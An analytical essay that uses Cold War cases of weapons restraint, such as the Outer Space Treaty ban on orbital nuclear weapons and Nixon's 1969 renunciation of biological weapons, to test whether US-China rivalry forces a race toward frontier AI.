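# Cold War rivals that gave up destabilizing weapons while still competing, and what this shows about frontier AI

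## The claim that rivalry forces a race, and the terms needed to test it

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Over the same years, they chose not to build, deploy or keep some weapons they could have had. They agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, the United States gave up its biological weapons, and both governments limited their defences against ballistic missiles. A state shows restraint when it chooses not to develop, test, deploy or keep a weapon or technology it could have, while the rivalry continues. Such decisions matter again because the United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and some policymakers and technologists have concluded that this competition forces both sides to race.

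The argument for racing is that the rivalry is real and the first side to build the most powerful AI will gain a great advantage over the other, so each side must try to be first.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, is one official body that drew this conclusion. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime American effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.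 It also proposed a "DX rating" for the things they need. This is the higher of two priority levels in US defence procurement, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Parts of such a programme soon appeared, though not under that name. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) lists three steps from the months around the change of president: new export controls on AI chips and models, Joe Biden's order to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and Donald Trump's support for Stargate, a private data-centre venture whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation.

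The commission's priorities then shifted. A new federal body for economic statecraft headed its 2025 list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), its AI proposals of November 2026 concern security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and conditions on chip exports to China. That summary mentions no crash programme for AGI. The belief in the contest has not weakened. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026) describes the United States and China as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades.

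The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI while competing over it. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. After the two met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls the rule the department's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term.

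### What the inference leaves out

Whether rivalry forces a race depends heavily on how great the advantage would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". For a state, that means being able to dominate all others, which takes far more than being much stronger than a rival. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

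Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of racing usually run together:

- An AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it remains the best American option even after rivals react.

Whether the rivalry is real matters mostly for the last of these, and the answer can count against racing, because a US project might provoke a Chinese project that would not otherwise exist. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the commission for citing no evidence of a Chinese government plan to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. Mateusz himself thought in early 2025 that the Chinese leadership mostly wanted particular applications of AI.

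Some of the people who argued for racing have since revised their case. Mateusz says two 2024 essays did the most to spread it: *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing gains in AI capability and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified. He also urged Washington to keep powerful chips from China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes how badly that was received there.

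Whether rivals must race also depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best and race only if they expect the other to race. AI Frontiers describes the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma. The illustrative values here show the difference, with a higher number being better for the side in question.

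| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so racing is worth one point more at every value of *p*. In the trust dilemma, racing is worth 2 + *p* and holding back is worth 1 + 3*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

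Higher stakes can raise or lower that threshold. AI Frontiers argues that the more dangerous a race is, the more uncertainty about the rival each side can tolerate. For example, if the value of a mutual race drops from 2 to 1.2, a one-in-six chance that the rival holds back is enough to justify restraint. But if the mutual race is still worth 2 and holding back alone means permanent domination, valued at −10 instead of 1, a side needs to be more than 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. A belief in decisive strategic advantage therefore makes restraint much harder to sustain without good ways to check what the rival is doing, though it does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

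### The counter-argument in three premises

The historical argument against the inference runs as follows.

1. Real rivals have forgone weapons they could have built.
2. They did so because certain conditions held.
3. Those conditions hold, or can be made to hold, for frontier AI.

The weak conclusion, that rivalry does not by itself force a race, needs only Premise 1. In principle, one sound case is enough to support it, because the original inference treats rivalry as sufficient for a race. The strong conclusion, that restraint on frontier AI is feasible, needs all three premises. Accepting the first because of the Cold War record does not commit a reader to the other two.

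An advocate of racing can grant the weak conclusion and reply that AI is a special case because the prize is so much larger. Mateusz makes the same distinction, saying that nobody expects nuclear or biological weapons to guarantee complete world domination. This is a serious reply, but it abandons the original inference from rivalry alone, because the argument now depends on a claim about AI. That claim is disputed. Rhodium Group treats the central question in US technology policy as whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive lead or have its effects gradually.

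Premise 2 is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is uneven. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits on weapons, notes that historians have few documents from key actors such as the Soviet Union and so struggle to judge whether particular negotiations succeeded. Motives were also mixed, and the study distinguishes three. Some people want disarmament because they blame war on the military-industrial interests that profit from it. Others want stability because they blame certain kinds of weapon. A third group wants advantage because it blames certain kinds of state and wants them constrained. One agreement can serve all three groups.

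The third purpose matters for the weak conclusion because it shows that rivals can accept restraint without becoming friendly, and can use a treaty to compete. In the naval agreements between the world wars, the United States and Britain secured a ratio of ten to six over Japan. Every signatory looked for an advantage within the rules, and Germany and Japan also cheated. The third purpose is less encouraging for the strong conclusion, since a limit that both sides accept because each expects to gain from it may last only as long as they both expect to gain.

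Studying only the weapons that rivals gave up also creates a selection problem, because any condition those cases share will seem to explain restraint. A condition explains restraint only if it was absent or weaker in cases where restraint failed, such as the hydrogen bomb and missiles that carry several warheads.

Expert opinion is least favourable to premise 3. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, but they do not conclude that nothing can be done. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, propose that leading states and companies set common standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, instead of trying to control AI as such.

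### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

Cold War strategists judged weapons largely by their effect on deterrence. One state deters another by convincing it that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good. A government that expects to lose its own capital an hour after it destroys its rival's has a strong reason not to attack.

The threat of retaliation works only if the weapons behind it can survive a first strike. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. The standard example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still fire after an attacker had destroyed every airfield and missile silo on land. When both states have such submarines and neither can shoot down the other's missiles, they are in a state of *mutual vulnerability*, which means that neither can protect itself from the other's retaliation.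 This is dangerous, but many strategists came to believe that it kept the peace because it removed any prospect of winning.

*Crisis stability* exists when neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation. Suppose two states each keep all their bombers on one open airfield. Whichever attacks first destroys the other's force, so a false radar alarm could lead even a government that wants peace to attack. If both disperse their bombers among hardened shelters, each can safely wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

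*Arms-race stability* exists when neither side has reason to answer the other's peacetime weapons purchases with more of its own. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and its rival builds 50 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. The state can restore its old threat with 50 more missiles, which gives the rival a reason to order more interceptors. By then both have spent a great deal, and neither has gained an advantage.

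A *destabilizing* technology raises the incentive to strike first in a crisis, pushes the rival to build more in reply, or both. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that stability theorists count even an effective missile defence as destabilizing, along with fast and accurate offensive missiles, because both threaten the rival's ability to retaliate and leave it to choose between using its weapons early and losing them. Although large land-based missiles and missile submarines can both destroy a city, these theorists regard the land-based missiles as destabilizing because similar missiles can find and destroy them, and the submarines as stabilizing because they are hard to find.

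Other scholars argue that weapons do not divide cleanly into stabilizing and destabilizing ones, that a state can rarely tell which kind its rival is deploying, or that governments do not base foreign policy on the distinction. Still others hold that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers so unlikely that the exact mix of forces hardly matters. The first two objections are strong against any fixed list of destabilizing weapons, but weaker against a judgement about a particular weapon in a particular setting. A missile in a known silo invites attack if the rival has accurate missiles and is much safer if the rival has none, so "destabilizing" is best understood as describing a weapon together with its circumstances.

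It is hard to judge whether AI is destabilizing. AI Frontiers argues that if superintelligence could disable nuclear forces, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres to stop it. On that view, the technology is destabilizing even before it exists. The RAND collection contains conflicting answers. James Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability. Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe, so even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could bring on a war. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners.

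### Four forms of restraint

Restraint covers several different acts. Four forms, each with one case, are enough to show the range.

| Form | What it means | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban before deployment | An agreement to forgo a weapon that neither side has yet fielded | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–1967 |
| Unilateral renunciation | Giving up a weapon by one's own decision, without waiting for the rival to do the same | US biological weapons, 1969 |
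| Negotiated limit | An agreement that caps a weapon both sides have or are building | The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972–2002 |
| Test moratorium | A pledge to stop a kind of test while keeping the weapon | US destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 |

These forms of restraint differ in how much one side must rely on the other. A state that renounces a weapon unilaterally accepts from the start that its rival may keep one. A negotiated limit makes each side's safety depend partly on the other's compliance, which is why negotiators argue so much over verification. A state that only pauses testing gives up less than in either of these cases, because it keeps the weapon in its arsenal.

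The 2022 pledge came three decades after the Cold War ended, but it belongs with the other three because it shows the same behaviour among the same powers. The United States gave up something it had shown it could do, while its military competition with Russia continued and a newer one with China grew.

### Frontier AI and the means of watching a rival

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the effort to build stronger ones. It differs from AGI and superintelligence, which are thresholds of ability. The frontier moves every few months, so a rule written around this year's best model may describe an ordinary product two years later. A nuclear warhead in orbit, by contrast, is the same sort of object it was in 1967. Diplomatic terms are also unsettled. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super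 intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether any future understanding would cover today's systems, later ones or both.

A state can give up a finished weapon and continue research, as several Cold War agreements allowed. Research and product are hard to separate in frontier AI, because a company that trains a stronger model already has the capability that a limit would aim to prevent.

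Whatever a limit covers, each side will want to know whether the other is keeping to it. During the Cold War, much of that knowledge came from *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other tools a state uses to watch a rival without its cooperation. The United States could count missile silos in Siberia from satellite photographs. Large data centres are also visible from orbit, and AI Frontiers expects their energy use to reveal a superintelligence project. But a photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions.

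## Banning a weapon before it is deployed: nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–1967

The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either had put one there, first in a UN resolution of 1963 and then in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. They did so even though American radars of the time, which could track objects in low orbit, could not show whether a satellite held a camera or a hydrogen bomb. Data centres pose the same problem, since observers can see the building from outside but not what its computers are running.

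### The weapon and its critics

An orbital bomb would have been a satellite that carried a nuclear warhead around the Earth in peacetime. On a radio command from its owner, a small rocket would slow the satellite, and the warhead would drop out of orbit onto its target. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space policy, military writers of the time liked the idea because they expected the warhead to strike within minutes, need few crews or ground bases, and be hard for an enemy to find and destroy. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, complained that the weapon's opponents had never weighed it on its merits. He thought adding such a force might make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, less sure of getting away with a surprise attack.

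Most planners who looked at the details were unconvinced by orbital weapons. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 88 minutes while the Earth turns some 22 degrees beneath it, so any one bomb comes within reach of a given target a few times a day at most. Keeping one always in range would take a large fleet. At orbital speed, a braking rocket that fires one second late moves the point of impact by more than seven kilometres, far too much to attack a missile silo. Orbital weapons would also cost more for a given warhead, because a rocket that can lift a warhead into orbit can deliver a heavier one to the same target as an ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

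A warhead in orbit would also be harder to control than a missile in a silo. Technicians can inspect and repair the missile, but the warhead would depend on a radio link for months or years, and a fault could leave it useless or bring it down in the wrong place. Its path would be predictable, so a rival could attack it. The United States already had missile submarines, which gave it a second-strike capability without these drawbacks. The CIA judged in 1962 that orbital weapons would compare badly with ICBMs until the end of the decade, though it thought Moscow might deploy one for propaganda.

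### Starfish Prime

Officials knew more about what a nuclear explosion would do in space, because both governments had set some off there. Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaii time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, was meant to show how such a blast affects missiles, satellites and radio. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, the sky turned green and then red, streetlamps went out and burglar alarms rang. According to The Space Review's *Nukes in space*, gamma rays from the bomb strip electrons from gases in the upper atmosphere, creating an electromagnetic pulse that overloads power and telephone lines.

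The explosion damaged satellites more slowly. The Earth's magnetic field trapped high-energy electrons from the explosion in belts around the planet, and the radiation wore out the solar cells and electronics of every satellite that crossed them. The damaged satellites included Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, the American navigation satellite Transit 4 and the Soviet Kosmos 5. Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched after the explosion, on 10 July, carried the first live transatlantic television pictures that month and failed in November.

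Buono lists at least six damaged satellites, while Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight of the 24 then in orbit. Starfish Prime may not have caused all the damage, since Soviet explosions over Kazakhstan in October 1962 added to the radiation.

Efforts to ban nuclear weapons in space began before Starfish Prime, which fits poorly with Porteous's account of the Outer Space Treaty as a lesson of that test. Canada had proposed a separate ban that spring, and President Kennedy ordered a review of American space diplomacy on 26 May, six weeks before the explosion. The test contributed more to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 and which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had made a major commitment to landing astronauts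 on the Moon, and within weeks of Starfish Prime he was asking his officials which of the remaining tests they could drop. A test ban does not stop a state from stationing an unexploded bomb in orbit, however, and states negotiated that question separately.

### Accepting a ban without inspection

Both governments had already said they favoured keeping nuclear weapons out of space, but only as part of general and complete disarmament, which nobody expected soon. Canada's proposal separated the ban from disarmament. The committee that carried out Kennedy's review advised him to oppose the proposal because it did not provide for inspection. According to Porteous, the advice was unanimous, though Buono records disagreement inside the committee.

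Inspection was risky for Washington too, because foreign inspectors close enough to a satellite to rule out a bomb would also be close enough to learn about America's secret reconnaissance satellites. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side, a problem known as the *transparency–security trade-off*.

In July 1962 Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". He told his officials to study a declaration that relied on each side's national technical means for verification. On 5 September the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He called doing so "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future, and added that an American programme would be the surest way to start a Soviet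 one. He warned that the United States would respond if the Soviet Union put such weapons in orbit first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected. They thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They also disliked the precedent of arms control without inspection, and feared that the Soviet Union would build an orbital weapon in secret. The CIA worried that Moscow would try to attach a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them, and Kaysen's *Memo to the Secretary of State* (1962) records his approval on 2 October. American officials raised the idea with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 17 October, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis. He replied that the United States would have to give up its foreign bases too.

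Within a year the Soviet position had changed. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff answered that Washington would not ask for it. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready for a ban. By then the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites and had stopped objecting to American ones.

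Kennedy's senior advisers settled the remaining points on 8 October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, said they could do without inspection because few objects would be in orbit, so "100 to 500" new ones would be a reason to worry. The military wanted to say "weapons of mass destruction" instead of "nuclear weapons", to leave room for small nuclear weapons in orbit, perhaps for shooting down missiles. Wiesner replied that making large numbers of armed defensive satellites legitimate would remove the only check on the arrangement. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, insisted that the phrase cover all nuclear weapons, and the general representing the Joint Chiefs gave way. The group also decided that the American statement should leave a basis for reopening verification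 later and for withdrawing if necessary, according to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963. It called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. The resolution was not binding, which suited Kennedy, who wanted to avoid a fight in Congress. Rusk told his colleagues that they were starting with the weakest kind of obligation and would see how far they got toward stronger ones.

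The United States and the Soviet Union submitted draft treaties in June 1966. The UN General Assembly approved an agreed text on 19 December, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. It took effect on 10 October that year.

Negotiating a binding treaty revived the argument about verification. In September 1966 the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but said that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. The administration replied in December, as quoted in The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, that a single bomb in space would not upset the strategic balance, and that a useful force would need many bombs and much supporting activity, which would be very hard to hide. According to a February 1967 memo, however, a small number could be launched undetected. The administration did not want to expose its own secrets to close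 that gap, and it had told its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

### What Article IV forbids

Under Article IV, states agree not to "place in orbit" anything that carries a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction. They also agree not to put these weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or to "station" them in space in some other way. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the phrase is usually taken to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The article's second paragraph bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on celestial bodies.

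The prohibition is narrower than many people assume.

| Activity | Position under Article IV |
|---|---|
| A satellite carrying a nuclear warhead | Forbidden |
| A nuclear weapon, military base or weapons test on the Moon | Forbidden |
| An ICBM that passes through space on its way to a target | Allowed |
| A nuclear-armed interceptor kept on the ground | Allowed |
| A reconnaissance satellite | Allowed |
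| A conventional weapon in orbit | Allowed on the usual reading, though some analysts disagree |
| Developing an orbital weapon, or flying one without its warhead | Allowed, in the American view since 1967 |
| Exploding a nuclear weapon in space | A matter for the 1963 test ban |

A state may leave the treaty on one year's notice. Parties may inspect installations on the Moon by arrangement, but the treaty gives them no access to satellites in orbit. In 1967 the United States held that a state could still use its own spacecraft to look closely at a suspect satellite, since looking does no harm. The US Air Force had planned an interceptor for close inspection, Program 922, and considered fitting it with detectors for nuclear material. The program lost its funding during the Vietnam War, and the interceptor never flew.

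### The fractional orbit

Twenty-four days after the treaty took effect, the US secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a *fractional orbital bombardment system* (FOBS). Time's *The Space Bomb* put the number of test launches at eleven since September 1966.

An ICBM on a normal path climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, high enough for the American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England to detect it from far off. The Soviet weapon used a large ICBM to put a warhead of one to three megatons into an orbit only about 160 kilometres up, low enough to evade some of those radars. It could also approach from the south, which they did not cover. A rocket would brake the warhead out of orbit before it had gone once round the Earth, roughly three minutes and 800 kilometres from its target, and nobody could tell where it would land until then.

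All this greatly reduced accuracy and payload. According to the Pentagon's transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), the United States had studied such a system years earlier and rejected it for that reason. McNamara thought the Soviet Union wanted it only to destroy American bombers on some 40 airfields before their crews could take off. He pointed out that there was no reason to use FOBS against a city, since a city cannot move in ten minutes. FOBS was therefore most useful in a first strike, which made it destabilizing.

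White House staff disagreed about how dangerous the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) was. Ginsburgh (1967), in *Further Thoughts on FOBS*, imagined the Soviet Union exploding a warhead over the United States every two minutes or so, to keep American missiles from leaving their silos safely until Soviet ICBMs and then bombers arrived. FOBS could open such an attack with less warning than ICBMs, and without the risk that submarines moving into position would reveal the plan. He thought it might lower the threshold for a Soviet first strike until better detection was ready, around mid-1970.

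Spurgeon Keeny, a colleague, replied that missiles on submarines or on land could do anything FOBS could do in such an attack, and that no Soviet planner could trust the scheme. He added that a new over-the-horizon radar had detected 18 of 20 comparable Soviet launches by day and 13 of 18 by night. Ginsburgh answered that nobody in the strategic business would call the night rate, about 70 per cent, high confidence.

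They also disagreed about whether the treaty allowed a FOBS. McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union had promised not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that a fractional orbit therefore did not break the promise. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day that Article IV contains no such phrase. He wrote, correctly, that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down early. He accepted that a test without a warhead broke no rule, but thought a FOBS carrying one would violate the treaty.

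Keeny agreed with Welsh that the test was lawful because the vehicle carried no warhead. He thought McNamara had created a problem by relying on the argument that it flew less than a full orbit. The same Soviet vehicle could clearly make several orbits, and if it did, with no evidence of a bomb on board, Washington would have to decide what to say. Keeny recommended playing down the partial-orbit argument. The State Department instead cabled every embassy that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful, so long as it did not complete an orbit.

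National Security Council staff made a better argument in a statement they drafted for a senator. They argued that Article IV was meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail. A FOBS missile would stay on the ground until war began, like an ICBM, which the treaty plainly does not cover. This reading fits the word "station", but it fits less well with the words "place in orbit", which set no minimum duration.

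The Space Review attributes this interpretation more to Washington's need for Soviet help with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than to a close reading of the Outer Space Treaty. Its article *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* adds that the same logic protected America's own nuclear-armed interceptors, which would also have entered space only in wartime.

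The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty it signed with the United States in 1979, banned the weapon. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks SALT II* shows that the treaty prohibited systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The negotiators probably would not have added those words if they had thought Article IV already covered FOBS. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviet Union gave up FOBS without ever having put a live warhead into orbit. It lost little by doing so, because new radars and warning satellites had by then removed most of the surprise that justified the weapon.

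### Restraint or lack of interest?

A sceptic can make a strong case that the ban changed nothing because neither government wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Gilpatric had called orbital weapons irrational a year before the resolution, and no American design got beyond the study stage. When the Soviet Union found a use for a low orbit, it built and deployed a weapon for it, and the Johnson administration interpreted the treaty to permit the weapon. Schelling had warned against treating a ban on weapons so difficult and expensive as a test of whether the superpowers were serious about disarmament.

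The ban did, however, have people to restrain in both countries. The Joint Chiefs opposed it in 1962 because they expected the technology to improve, and in 1963 they were still trying to keep room for small nuclear weapons in orbit. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning an orbital defence armed with nuclear weapons, and the State Department concluded internally that such a defence would violate the new treaty. Soviet engineers had been working on orbital and near-orbital missiles since 1961.

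American restraint was also conditional. Under a 1963 policy paper in the State Department's historical series, the United States would keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit only "so long as the USSR refrains". That condition matters because each government could have built the weapon out of fear of the other, even while thinking it a poor one. Khrushchev had boasted of orbital bombs, and the Air Force used the likelihood of a Soviet programme as its main argument for an American one. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned Kennedy that each new system would lead to a countermeasure, and then to a counter against that, in what it called a "grim game". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* points to a further motive, the political trouble that Soviet bombs constantly passing overhead would have caused.

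The second case seems better, but only in a modest form. There is little sign that either government gave up a weapon it badly wanted. The ban probably removed a reason to build a bad weapon as insurance, at a time when neither side could see inside the other's satellites. The Soviet Union kept the warheads for FOBS, its fractional orbital bombardment system, on the ground, as the treaty required. But it also had a military reason to do so, because multiple orbits would have given the Americans more warning and more time to attack the weapon. The episode therefore supports the claim that rivals can forgo a weapon they could build, but it does not show that they will do so when the weapon is valuable.

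### The ban since 2021

The questions raised in 1967 came up again in 2021, when press reports said that China had sent a hypersonic glider most of the way around the world before bringing it down. The US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, described the system as a kind of fractional orbital bombardment system that could carry a nuclear warhead. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Under the Johnson administration's reading of the Outer Space Treaty, the test broke no rule even if Kendall was right. The Space Review notes that this reading leaves no legal grounds for protest if China or Russia deploys such a weapon. SALT II, the only agreement that named fractional orbits, never bound China and lapsed long ago.

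The allegation against Russia is more serious for the treaty. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and that it was not yet operational. Vladimir Putin denied it. The United States and Japan then put a resolution to the UN Security Council reaffirming the duty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Russia vetoed it on 24 April 2024, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. Russia argued that the text should have covered all weapons in space. Article IV does not cover them all, but that gap does not explain why Russia, which already accepts the nuclear ban, would refuse to reaffirm it.

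A weapon of this kind would also undermine the reasoning that let Kennedy and Johnson do without inspection. They were thinking of bombs meant for targets on the ground. One or two of those would make no difference, and a large force would be visible. But a single bomb might be enough against satellites. Porteous cites a study by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency that found one low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. About 10,000 satellites were active in 2024, more than 8,000 of them in low orbit. Wiesner's alarm signal is also gone, because companies now routinely launch hundreds of objects.

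Porteous proposes adding the inspection that the negotiators left out. States would agree on rules for approaching one another's satellites safely, including minimum distances and set paths. They would give notice of any spacecraft carrying nuclear material, even for power or propulsion, so that a reactor would not cause a false alarm. Inspecting craft would carry gamma-ray or X-ray instruments designed to detect only whether a warhead is present. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which let one party prove a fact without disclosing the information behind it.

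The proposal would ease the trade-off that stopped inspection in the 1960s, and the United States no longer keeps the existence of its spy satellites secret. The proposal's weak point is the sensor's range. Porteous writes that modern instruments can detect nuclear material from "significant distances" but gives no figure. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a sensor 100 metres away receives a hundredth of what it would receive at ten, and shielding reduces that further. Inspectors therefore seem to need to approach closely, and a military satellite's owner may mistake the approach for the start of an attack. Porteous regards politics as the main obstacle, and the Russian veto supports that view. At the end of 2026, the treaty still gives no state the right to examine a satellite in orbit, and the dispute over the Russian weapon is still between American intelligence claims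 and a Russian denial.

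## Giving up a weapon alone: biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use organisms such as bacteria and viruses to cause disease in people, animals or crops. The army had worked on these weapons for more than 25 years and had both stocks and a factory, whereas American work on nuclear weapons in orbit had never got beyond studies. Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return, so his decision was a *unilateral renunciation*. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty against the weapons and secretly expanded its own programme, so the episode also shows the risk of giving up a weapon when a rival may cheat.

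### The American arsenal

The American programme began during the Second World War. Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland did most of the research, and a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the organisms, known as agents. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, listed three kinds of stock: lethal agents, "incapacitants" meant to make people ill without killing many of them, and agents that destroy crops.

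The stocks for use against people were small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, measured them "in terms of pounds, not tons", according to minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014). He said that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year and that 80 per cent of the programme was research, development and testing. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a guide to declassified documents, mentions more than 200 pounds of anthrax, a bacterium whose spores often kill people who breathe them in. Stocks of crop agents were larger. Living agents decay, so the army had to keep replacing them. The NSC staff gave the example of 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus, at a cost of $800,000 a year.

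A few pounds could still do great harm, since the staff thought a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles. The army had studied how an attack might spread. Wampler quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin on mock attacks in which researchers dropped light bulbs full of a simulated agent in the New York subway and sprayed another from briefcases at Washington's National Airport. In Utah, researchers blew the bacteria that cause Q fever over vaccinated soldiers who had volunteered.

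### From chemical scandals to a presidential review

The public anger that led to the review was mostly about chemical weapons, which poison people instead of infecting them. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after the army sprayed the nerve agent VX from an aircraft in a test at nearby Dugway Proving Ground. In Vietnam, American forces used tear gas and herbicides, which many governments regarded as chemical warfare. Television reports in early 1969 drew more attention to the subject, and few critics distinguished between chemical and biological weapons.

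Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, for an immediate National Security Council (NSC) review. Kissinger's staff also wanted one. On 28 May Kissinger issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), instructing the agencies to examine the threat from other countries, how useful the weapons were, and American testing and stockpiles. He also asked them to consider whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using chemical and biological weapons in war, which the Senate had never approved.

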